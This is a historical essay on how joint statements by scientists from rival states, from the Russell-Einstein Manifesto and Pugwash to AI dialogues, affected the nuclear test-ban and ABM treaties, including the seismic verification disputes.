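# Joint Statements by Scientists from Rival States and the International Agreements That Followed, from Pugwash to AI

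## What a joint statement can do, and how to tell whether it did

Since the 1950s, scientists from several countries, including military rivals, have met and signed joint statements that warn governments of a danger or ask them to act on it. The subjects have included nuclear test explosions, missile defence, germ weapons, gene editing and artificial intelligence. Treaties followed some of these statements but not others, and historians still disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve for those treaties.

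Two cases show the difficulty. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. The signatories asked governments to end the arms race and stop testing nuclear weapons. Eight years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control in an open letter that thousands of researchers eventually signed. In November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss such weapons, met in Geneva. All 128 have a say, and they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with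 minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

A treaty followed the manifesto, while the open letter has been followed by deadlock. The number of signatories doesn't explain the difference, since the manifesto had eleven and the letter had thousands. Nor does time, since the letter has already had three years more than passed between the manifesto and the treaty. Looking for the explanation in the two texts assumes that the manifesto contributed to the treaty, but by 1963 the nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop exploding bombs in the open air. The letter may also have changed things in Geneva without producing a treaty. Judging what each statement did requires some vocabulary and then a test.

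### The forms a statement takes

The Russell-Einstein text is a public manifesto, in which a few famous people address the world and rely on their reputations to be heard. Its claim to speak across the Cold War divide was weak. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, point out that only one of the eleven signatories, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Eastern bloc. The 2015 letter is closer to a mass petition, in which the organisers fix the wording in advance, people choose whether to sign, and the influence depends on the number of signatures.

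A negotiated conference statement takes more work. The participants spend days together arguing over the wording, so anyone who signs has accepted a compromise with people from the other side. The manifesto's signatories had called for such a conference, and it met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it, and twenty-two scientists came, four of them from the Soviet Union. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash Conference.

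Much of what Pugwash did after that was Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between influential private people from rival states. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981, long after the practice began. Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) distinguish it from Track 1.5, in which government officials also take part, but unofficially. The distinction is blurry because private participants sometimes come with something close to instructions from home. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones, much as the Soviet delegates did at Pugwash. Participants with these connections may be less free to speak, but better placed to be heard at home.

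A dialogue does not have to produce any text. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping who said what confidential, then considering a short public readout of the points of agreement. Pugwash scientists aimed to pass their findings quietly to governments through political contacts.

Unlike all of these, a commissioned assessment begins when governments ask scientists to report on the state of the evidence. It is not strictly a joint statement, but it competes with joint statements for the same readers, and it already has an audience, while the signers of a petition have to win one.

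### What governments can do in reply

Governments can respond with a binding agreement, a treaty or convention that creates duties under international law for the states that join it, or with a political commitment, a promise without legal force. The two can be hard to tell apart. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works to codify international law, has been drafting guidance on the question, and the chair of its drafting committee presented it in June 2026. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) explains that the provisional definition covers written agreements between states or international organisations that do not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law.

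Whether a text is binding depends on the common intention of the participants. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the question, though other provisions, such as a procedure for settling disputes, may contradict it. Where no clause settles the question, lawyers have to weigh the wording, the circumstances and the states' later conduct together. The title does not decide whether a text is binding. In a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice held that a document the two states had called a memorandum of understanding was a treaty. The draft covers only written texts, but the committee noted that spoken agreements can also be binding or non-binding.

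Governments sometimes leave an agreement's legal status open on purpose. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report at Geneva, and that the states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still undecided. They have promised to keep talking but have not reached an agreement about weapons.

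For comparing cases, five outcomes are enough:

1. Nothing: no government changes its rules or promises anything.
2. National rules: governments change their own laws, guidelines or funding conditions without owing each other anything, as the United States did after biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering.
3. A political commitment.
4. A binding agreement.
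5. A binding agreement that its parties keep.

The outcomes are ordered by how much states have promised one another, not by how much they change in practice. A national rule enforced by inspectors may restrain more laboratories than a communiqué does. The last two outcomes are separate because a state can sign an agreement and still cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its word, is therefore important.

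### Routes from a signature to a decision

Scientists do not sign treaties, so a joint statement can work only through the people who do. It can influence them in several ways.

A joint statement can give leaders an idea they did not have. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, a review of research on how experts influence governments, retells an example from trade policy. Governments once did not think of services as part of trade and considered it risky to open them to foreign competition. A network of specialists persuaded them that doing so would benefit the public, and services entered the world trade talks. The specialists' influence faded once governments had taken up the idea, so the absence of scientists from final negotiations does not show that they had no influence.

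Scientists can also try to persuade well-connected colleagues from the rival state, who then lobby their own leaders. This matters most where the rival government is closed to outside opinion. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the best-known case for this route, using the example of Soviet scientists and missile defence. For it to work, the colleague has to change his mind, have access to his leaders, use that access, and be believed. Staff at USIP call the passage of ideas from a dialogue to officials "transfer" and regard some connection to the formal policy process as a mark of the more successful dialogues.

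A joint statement can also make a more technical contribution by solving a verification problem. Two governments may both prefer a ban to an arms race and still refuse to sign because neither can detect cheating by the other. If scientists show that instruments can distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, for example, they remove an objection that moral appeals could not. The same work can backfire if it shows that the instruments cannot tell them apart.

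Scientists mostly use manifestos and petitions to reach the public, hoping that alarmed voters will push their leaders to act. This works unevenly between rivals, since a campaign that fills newspapers in one country may go unnoticed in the other. A government under pressure at home may then want a treaty more than its adversary does, which puts it in an awkward bargaining position.

Finally, meeting year after year builds trust. Participants learn which of the other side's worries are sincere, and they can keep meeting when official talks collapse. For AI, Guest and colleagues add that a readout can publicly establish that experts in both the United States and China are worried, so that neither side neglects safety because it assumes the other won't reciprocate.

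Trust between scientists does not amount to trust between governments, and the meetings can arouse suspicion. Pugwash organisers had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while critics in the West called them communist stooges. The organisers were wary even of the word "peace", because Western audiences associated it with Soviet propaganda. Guest and colleagues foresee a similar risk for AI dialogues, where outsiders may see participants as consorting with an adversary and officials may see them as meddling in foreign policy.

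### Epistemic communities

The usual theory of how experts sway governments comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project that follows from these. The shared causal beliefs distinguish it from an interest group. Haas argues that if the evidence turned against those beliefs, the community's members would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. Such a community gains influence when decision-makers are uncertain about a complex problem, and often only after a shock or crisis has disrupted their habits. Its influence lasts if members gain positions in ministries, regulatory agencies or international secretariats.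 Haas adds that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve, and that politics tends to decide the issue where the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions.

Later researchers added to the list of conditions. Cross's survey of their findings lists access to all the top decision-makers, good quantitative data, a problem about natural rather than social systems, goals that fit existing institutions, and starting while the terms of the debate are still open. Cross adds her own hypothesis that the group's internal cohesion matters a great deal. On that view, a petition starts at a disadvantage, because ten thousand people who have never met may agree on a paragraph without agreeing on why it is true or what should happen next.

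Critics have objected that the theory assumes experts have access to policymakers, and that what experts present as expertise may reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests. The second objection is serious between rival states, because each government has reason to suspect the other side's scientists of this. Expert consensus can also count against an agreement. Haas notes that experts on international commodity arrangements agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and that the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed.

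### Testing for influence

A treaty may follow a joint statement without resulting from it. Haas describes the research needed to show influence as straightforward but painstaking. It requires identifying the members of an expert community and their beliefs, tracing what they did, finding the alternatives that their influence ruled out, and considering other explanations. For joint statements, this involves three checks.

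The first is a documented path from signatories to decision-makers. For example, a physicist signs in March and briefs a minister's adviser in June, and the adviser's memorandum repeats the argument in September. The same wording in a leader's statements is much weaker evidence, because negotiators often borrow the other side's reasoning to win support for a deal. How much a missing path proves depends on the archives, and it proves little if the government kept its deliberations secret.

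The next check is against rival explanations. The weapon may have been too expensive, or its own engineers may have stopped believing in it. A crisis may have frightened the leaders, or they may have wanted a diplomatic success and taken the nearest one available. Haas concedes that politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and later to spread the blame if it goes wrong. In that situation the documented path will be excellent, with meetings, memoranda and all, and the scientists will have changed nothing. (Haas adds that experts brought in for show sometimes steer the policy somewhere its sponsors had not intended.)

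The last check is to judge the statement's counterfactual influence, which is the difference it made compared with a world without it. Without the scientists there might have been no treaty, a treaty some years later, one with weaker terms, or exactly the same one. Haas suggests comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing policy before and after their involvement. For treaties between two superpowers there is seldom a second pair to compare, so the answer remains a judgement and should be given with a degree of confidence.

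Reputation is a poor substitute for these checks. Kraft and Sachse take Pugwash's two unsuccessful nominations for the Nobel Peace Prize in the 1960s as a strong sign that it had some success in its first decade. The nominations show that people admired Pugwash, but not that it influenced any government. Early accounts of its achievements also came largely from participants. Later scholars have credited it with ideas behind the 1963 test ban, but Kraft and Sachse describe current understanding of its workings as only partial.

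### Why the famous successes mislead

Political scientists warn against selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they ended in the result one wants to explain. Suppose scientists have issued a hundred joint statements, ninety with Nobel laureates among the signatories and ten without, and treaties followed nine of the ninety and one of the ten. Someone who studies only the ten statements that were followed by treaties will find laureates behind nine of them and conclude that laureates make a treaty more likely. Counting the ninety statements that were not followed by a treaty shows that the rate is one in ten with or without laureates.

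Studying a celebrated case on its own can show in detail how influence travels and how large the effect can be when everything goes right. This is useful if most of the value of such efforts comes from a few great successes. But a single success cannot show how often similar efforts fail, or which of its features mattered. Learning that requires comparing it with a similar case that ended differently, such as comparing the ozone layer with climate change. Even then, the sample will lean towards success, because historians rarely write about private dialogues that came to nothing.

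## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996

Governments have negotiated over nuclear test explosions in two rounds. The first, from 1957 to 1963, ended in a treaty that allowed underground testing to continue. The second began in the mid-1980s and ended in 1996 with a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, which has still not entered into force. Scientists from rival states signed appeals and advised diplomats in the first round, and in the second some of them also went to the other side's test site and set up instruments.

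### Fallout and the first appeals

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT and about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, landed on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew and making several others seriously ill. About half of the radioactivity came down nearby, and the rest rose into the stratosphere and settled over the whole world during the following years. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, dates the global movement against testing from this event.

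Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project, studied the fallout from the boat. He concluded that American officials were trying to hide an additional fission stage that made the bomb exceptionally dirty. He told Bertrand Russell, who gave a BBC radio talk on thermonuclear war in December 1954 and received so many letters that he decided to ask eminent people to sign a warning. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that Russell learned of Einstein's death from the captain of a plane to Paris, assumed that the project was over, and then found Einstein's signed letter waiting at his hotel.

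In the manifesto, Russell and his co-signatories claimed to speak as members of a species that might not survive, not for any country or ideology. They asked for an end to testing, but the text did not address how one government might check that another had stopped. Russell wanted a balance of left and right among the signatories but had to find it mostly within the West. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, for example, was a declared communist.

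The conference that the manifesto called for took two years to arrange. Russell had planned it for New Delhi in December 1956, but cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, then accepted Eaton's offer of his house in Pugwash. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including China, met there. Rotblat thought they would probably break up in disagreement, but they agreed unanimously to continue as an organisation.

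Pugwash soon lost interest in issuing manifestos. When Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked American and British colleagues what kind of meetings they wanted, very few chose large gatherings that would issue public resolutions. The rest preferred private meetings, either to clarify their own thinking or to influence governments directly. Pugwash made an exception in September 1958, when its leaders presented a declaration on war, testing and the duties of scientists to nearly 10,000 people in Vienna. Thousands of scientists later endorsed it.

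The mass appeal against testing came instead from Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate who had also signed the manifesto. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from 9,235 scientists asking for an international agreement to stop testing at once. The total later passed 11,000, with signatories from both blocs. Pauling predicted that continued testing would cause more cancer deaths. Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote the hydrogen bomb, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both could be right, since a risk too small for any one person to notice causes many deaths when the whole world is exposed to it.

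### The network the experts agreed on in 1958

Diplomats had been stuck since 1946 because the United States wanted a working control system before any ban and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. At talks in London in 1957, both sides began to see a test ban as a manageable first step, and the Soviet delegation accepted the idea of monitoring posts on its territory. President Eisenhower then proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he agreed in May 1958.

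The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. Its report resembles a commissioned assessment more than a joint statement, because governments chose the delegates and set the question. Washington deliberately chose a team with mixed views on a ban. According to the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), it had one opponent, one moderate supporter and a neutral chairman.

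The experts had little trouble detecting explosions in the air or the sea, which produce sound waves, radio signals and debris. A deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, and so do earthquakes. The experts knew one way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground should rise first at some stations and drop first at others. A single station that recorded a drop would therefore rule out an explosion, provided that its record was genuine. Western experts pointed out that anyone could turn a recorded rise into a drop by switching a few wires, and refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

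The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the network had to detect. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical dispute by a seismologist and a Defense Department official, describes the negotiations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton, a thousand tons of TNT, would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British team, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected these to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to at least five kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima yield.

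Both sides accepted Penney's plan and declared "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year. The scientists probably influenced him unusually quickly, but he had asked for their advice and wanted a reason to act.

Two weaknesses remained. First, events that the network could not identify would require site inspections, and the Soviet experts expected 20 such events a year and the Americans 100. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, whereas the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The two sides did not settle this dispute. Second, the experts had based their estimates for underground tests on a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier of September 1957.

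### How new data divided the experts

In October 1958, after the experts had left Geneva, the United States set off another series of tests, Hardtack II, several of them underground. The signals were weaker than the Rainier test had suggested. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the agreed network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. James Fisk, who had chaired the American team in Geneva, assured officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions.

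Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then described a way to cheat. If a country exploded a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the rock would absorb less of the shock, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. On that estimate, a 300-kiloton test could pass for a one-kiloton test. A government panel soon reduced the likely factor to about ten, but the idea had already hurt the prospects for a ban. Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban, helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation and later said that the Russians seemed stunned by the implication that they might cheat this way.

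Experts from the two sides met again in November and December 1959 to examine the Hardtack data. According to Barth, they quarreled along national lines on almost every point. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, treated the 1958 report as a contract and rejected the new measurements because the Americans had not used the seismograph it specified. Fisk answered that no existing instrument, including the Soviet ones, met the specification.

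The sharpest dispute was about a formula. Both sides wanted to convert the yield of an explosion, Y in kilotons, into the magnitude, M, that a seismograph would register. From largely the same explosions they drew different lines:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and differ most for the small tests that mattered for the network. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, the network would have to distinguish such a test from 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American formula, but only 3,000 by the Soviet one. The 1958 conference had assumed 10,000.

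Each side had some basis for its position. The Soviet scientists left out readings taken between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens the seismic waves. The Americans kept every reading, and the statistician John Tukey accused the Soviet side of distorting the numbers. Richards and Zavales think the Soviet complaint about these distances had more substance than the complaint about the instruments. But both governments had given their scientists broad instructions before the meeting, and Fedorov's were in effect to save the 1958 agreement. In the end, the delegations attached three separate statements of their views to a common report.

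Haas expects politics to decide the outcome when, as here, the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided. Later findings were much closer to the Soviet optimism of 1959 than to American caution. Seismologists found that the world has far fewer earthquakes of the relevant size than Romney had estimated, and that rock at the main Soviet test site transmits shocks better than rock in Nevada. A magnitude of 4.75, which the Americans had equated with about 20 kilotons, therefore corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet site. From 1963 onwards, seismologists also worked out that an earthquake produces much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion whose deep waves are equally strong. This was the most useful discovery, because it gave them a far better test than the first movement of the ground. By the early 1970s, the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China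 that they could mistake for a five-kiloton explosion was about zero a year, compared with Romney's estimate of 100 to 500.

### Inspections and black boxes

Meanwhile the negotiators argued about inspections. American officials thought they were needed to deter cheating, while the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. For three years the two sides exchanged figures for the number of inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. The early figures come from Richards and Zavales, and the last American one from *Towards a Test Ban* in The Harvard Crimson (March 1963).

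| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | about 20 | no number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | fewer than before, number unstated | none |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| By March 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Pugwash made its most specific contribution at its London conference in September 1962, where three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes". A country could host them without admitting foreign staff to run them, and any tampering would be detectable. Moscow took up the idea after the Cuban missile crisis the following month. Its negotiators suggested three sites and offered to let international personnel help install the equipment.

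Western governments liked the boxes as an addition to inspections but rejected them as a replacement. In a written answer to Parliament in December, a British minister said that unmanned stations could not identify every seismic event (Hansard, 1962). In private talks, American officials thought seven stations might be enough, but the Soviet side would accept only three. The Federation of American Scientists told its members in March 1963 that Washington might reduce its demand for inspections further if the rest of the system were foolproof.

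Domestic opposition in the United States was a larger obstacle to a comprehensive ban than the gap between seven inspections and three. Teller was telling Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced halt to testing, and President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and wanted more. Richards and Zavales judge that Congress would probably not have supported a comprehensive ban even with a number of inspections that Moscow accepted. Better seismology would have removed one of the opponents' arguments, but many of them wanted to go on testing anyway.

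On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not also ask for a pause in underground tests. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried once more for a complete ban but gave up within days. By 25 July the three governments had agreed on a text almost identical to a Western draft of the previous August. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and provides for no inspectors, control posts or black boxes, because each side could watch for the banned explosions from outside the other's borders. Underground testing stayed legal because, on the evidence available in 1963, the Americans thought it was the only kind they could not police without inspections on Soviet territory.

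The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The American military chiefs had supported it in return for a promise of an extensive underground test programme. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions, about one a week.

### How much credit the scientists deserve for 1963

The treaty's scope suggests that it was a response to fallout. It banned the tests that spread radioactivity across borders and allowed those that did not, and von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty rather than an arms-control treaty. Scientists did much to make fallout a public issue. People could not see or feel strontium-90 in milk, but a survey of children's teeth in St Louis helped alarm them about it. In 1962 governments exploded more nuclear weapons than in any other year, and some American scientists warned that radioactive iodine was reaching dangerous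 levels. Lawrence Wittner, the main historian of the anti-nuclear movement, credits popular protest with a leading role in restraining governments.

Protest explains the Western offer better than the Soviet acceptance, because Khrushchev did not answer to voters. He had refused a ban of roughly this kind when Eisenhower suggested it in April 1959, and again when the West proposed a full draft in August 1962. He also ignored Andrei Sakharov, a designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, who estimated that long-lived carbon-14 from testing would cause huge numbers of cancers and genetic defects, and pleaded for fewer large tests.

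Several other things had changed by July 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The Soviet Union had completed two years of very large test explosions, and the Americans had learned to test underground and were losing interest in the largest warheads. Kennedy wanted a first success in arms control, Britain's prime minister Harold Macmillan had pressed both superpowers to resume talks, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. People other than scientists also took part in the informal diplomacy. Kraft and Sachse cite research by Allen Pietrobon on Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963.

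The Pugwash contribution is better documented than most. A proposal by named scientists became Soviet negotiating policy within about two months. This is consistent with the participants' different standing at home. Kraft and Sachse describe Soviet members as part of an elite with direct links to the Kremlin, while the historian Paul Rubinson finds that Washington viewed American members with suspicion. But the proposal concerned underground tests, which the 1963 treaty did not cover, so the best-documented influence of Pugwash in this period was on the failed effort to reach a comprehensive ban.

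The three governments would probably have signed much the same treaty at about the same time without Pugwash. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence because the conferences were confidential, so important conversations may have gone unrecorded, and the exchange over black boxes may have helped to keep talks going through a difficult winter. A treaty in 1963 seems much less likely without the scientists, including Pauling, who measured and publicised fallout.

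British Pugwash (2025) says the conferences are widely credited with laying foundations for the 1963 treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The evidence for these claims is uneven. For missile defence, scholars have traced particular arguments to particular Soviet scientists. Barth, in later work that Kraft and Sachse quote, credits the conferences with ideas behind the 1963 and non-proliferation treaties. For chemical and biological weapons, Kraft and Sachse rely on articles by Julian Perry Robinson and Martin Kaplan, and Kaplan had been Pugwash's secretary general.

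Rubinson has also reviewed the literature on Pugwash for a project funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2019) summarises the review for the funder in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. He reports that historians associate Pugwash above all with the treaties of 1963 and 1972, and that people closely involved in both negotiations credited the conferences directly. Their testimony is stronger evidence than general reputation, but it comes from people who valued the meetings, and Karnofsky concedes that a literature review is not a detailed case for impact. He is struck by how little Pugwash cost. The American group hoped for $50,000 in 1963 and managed on about half that in most years, so even a small effect would have been good value for money.

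In 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world affairs. The committee did not say which agreements had resulted from those efforts. Pauling was awarded his Peace Prize on the day the 1963 treaty came into force, which has encouraged people to think that one caused the other.

### The seismic stations of 1986

The idea of putting instruments in the other side's country returned a generation later. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the new Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined and doubted that anyone could verify a halt. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, wanted to answer those doubts with openness. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources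 Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed that each side's scientists would set up seismic stations near the other's test site.

By July American university seismologists were installing equipment about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Edward Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives, held up the first seismogram in the chamber. That summer the House voted for the United States to join the moratorium, but the provision never became law. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In 1988 the two governments officially took up the monitoring that the academics had begun, and each measured one explosion at the other's test site.

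The stations in Kazakhstan provided evidence that no joint statement could. Pauling's signatories could say that governments ought to stop testing, and the experts of 1958 could say that a monitoring network would work, but after Hardtack any such claim depended on which seismologists one believed. The stations gave Americans records they had collected themselves. Their location also helped, because stations within about a thousand kilometres of an explosion receive stronger signals than more distant ones and can detect smaller tests. The visit showed that Moscow would admit foreign scientists to a region it had guarded for decades, which would have been an odd risk for a government planning to cheat. Members of Congress, few of whom would have read a communiqué, could also look at the seismograms.

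A demonstration is harder to arrange than a letter because a government must agree to host it. Six scientists proposed much the same thing in London in 1962, but their two governments could not agree on how many monitoring stations to install. In 1986 Gorbachev had already decided that he wanted a test ban, and he allowed Velikhov to go ahead. The stations therefore had little effect on Soviet policy but a larger one on the American debate.

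Pugwash can claim some background role. Velikhov had attended its conferences, and Rubinson's review records that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. This was a politician's generous remark to an ally, and Wittner also credits the wider anti-nuclear movement. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) makes the more modest and more plausible claim that American and Soviet physicists had formed informal contacts when relations between their governments were poor, and that these became useful once Gorbachev was in power.

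### The treaty of 1996

Another group of scientists worked on the same problem with much less publicity and issued no appeals. Governments had set up the Group of Scientific Experts at the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1976, and seismologists from both blocs spent the next twenty years designing a worldwide exchange of earthquake data. They ran large trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995 that grew into the treaty's monitoring system. When diplomats began to negotiate a complete ban in January 1994, they had a largely finished monitoring plan, which earlier negotiators had failed to agree on.

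The Cold War was also over, and Kazakhstan, now independent, had closed the Soviet test site on its territory. Spector's *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin* reports that nine members of the Pugwash executive wrote to Presidents Bush and Yeltsin in June 1992 asking for a permanent end to testing. Later that year the Senate voted to halt American tests. The vote drew on years of campaigning, and nothing suggests that the letter decided it. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted other states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and many of those states expected a test ban in exchange.

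The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Its monitoring system includes 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The total of 170 is the same as in a version of Penney's plan that negotiators discussed in 1960. Other sensors listen for sound waves in the air and sea and sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty settles the old argument over whether on-site inspections should be automatic or subject to a veto by putting each request to a vote. Any state can request an inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agree.

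The inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations, so any one of them can block it. The United States signed in 1996, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999 after opponents questioned both the monitoring and the reliability of untested warheads. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same position as the United States, which brought the number of missing ratifications to nine.

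As of late 2026, the 1996 treaty is still not in force, although its monitoring stations are running and detected all six North Korean tests. Von Hippel noted in November 2025 that no country except North Korea had tested since 1998, and that North Korea had last tested in 2017. A few days earlier, President Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said that the planned work would not involve nuclear explosions.

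## Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming nuclear missile or warhead in flight. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up nearly all such defences, leaving most of their own people exposed to each other's weapons. For years American scientists had been explaining to Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings that grew out of them, why this would make both countries safer. Scholars have traced the scientists' influence on this treaty more closely than on the test ban, and the evidence is better, but it does not show whether Soviet scientists persuaded their own leaders.

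### Why a shield can make both sides less safe

In the early 1960s neither superpower could stop the other's missiles. Each relied on deterrence. As long as enough of its missiles would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker, the other side had no reason to attack. American scientists feared that missile defences would upset this balance. A country facing a defence would build more warheads to overwhelm it, speeding up the arms race. In a crisis, a defended country would have a reason to strike first, because its interceptors might stop the few missiles the enemy had left but not a full attack. Rani Martin (2022), in a case study of how Pugwash affected the treaty, calls this the strategic stability argument.

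If two countries each had 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy nine out of ten of the victim's missiles before launch, the victim would still have 100 to fire back. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, once estimated that 100 to 200 rockets would be enough to reassure each side. On that basis, if no government would accept 100 warheads on its cities, neither country would attack. But if each country then put 100 interceptors around its cities, and every interceptor stopped one warhead, the attacker could block all 100 warheads fired back.

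| Missiles on each side | Interceptors on each side | Missiles that survive a surprise attack | Warheads that land in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

If two rival countries each have 1,000 missiles and 100 interceptors, and a first strike would destroy 900 of the other side's missiles, the attacker's interceptors could stop the remaining 100. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike before the other does. Without interceptors, neither would have that reason, because the 100 surviving missiles would hit whichever country struck first.

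To ensure that 100 warheads get through again, each country needs 200 surviving missiles, and so 2,000 in all. Each has added 1,000 missiles in response to 100 interceptors, and neither is safer than before.

Real interceptors sometimes miss, which makes matters worse. A cautious planner assumes the other side's defence will work and builds the full 2,000 missiles. If half the interceptors then fail, 150 warheads land instead of 100, and the defended country would have been better off without interceptors. But if the interceptors guard missiles instead of cities, they stop 100 of the 1,000 attacking warheads and 190 missiles survive instead of 100, so striking first becomes less attractive.

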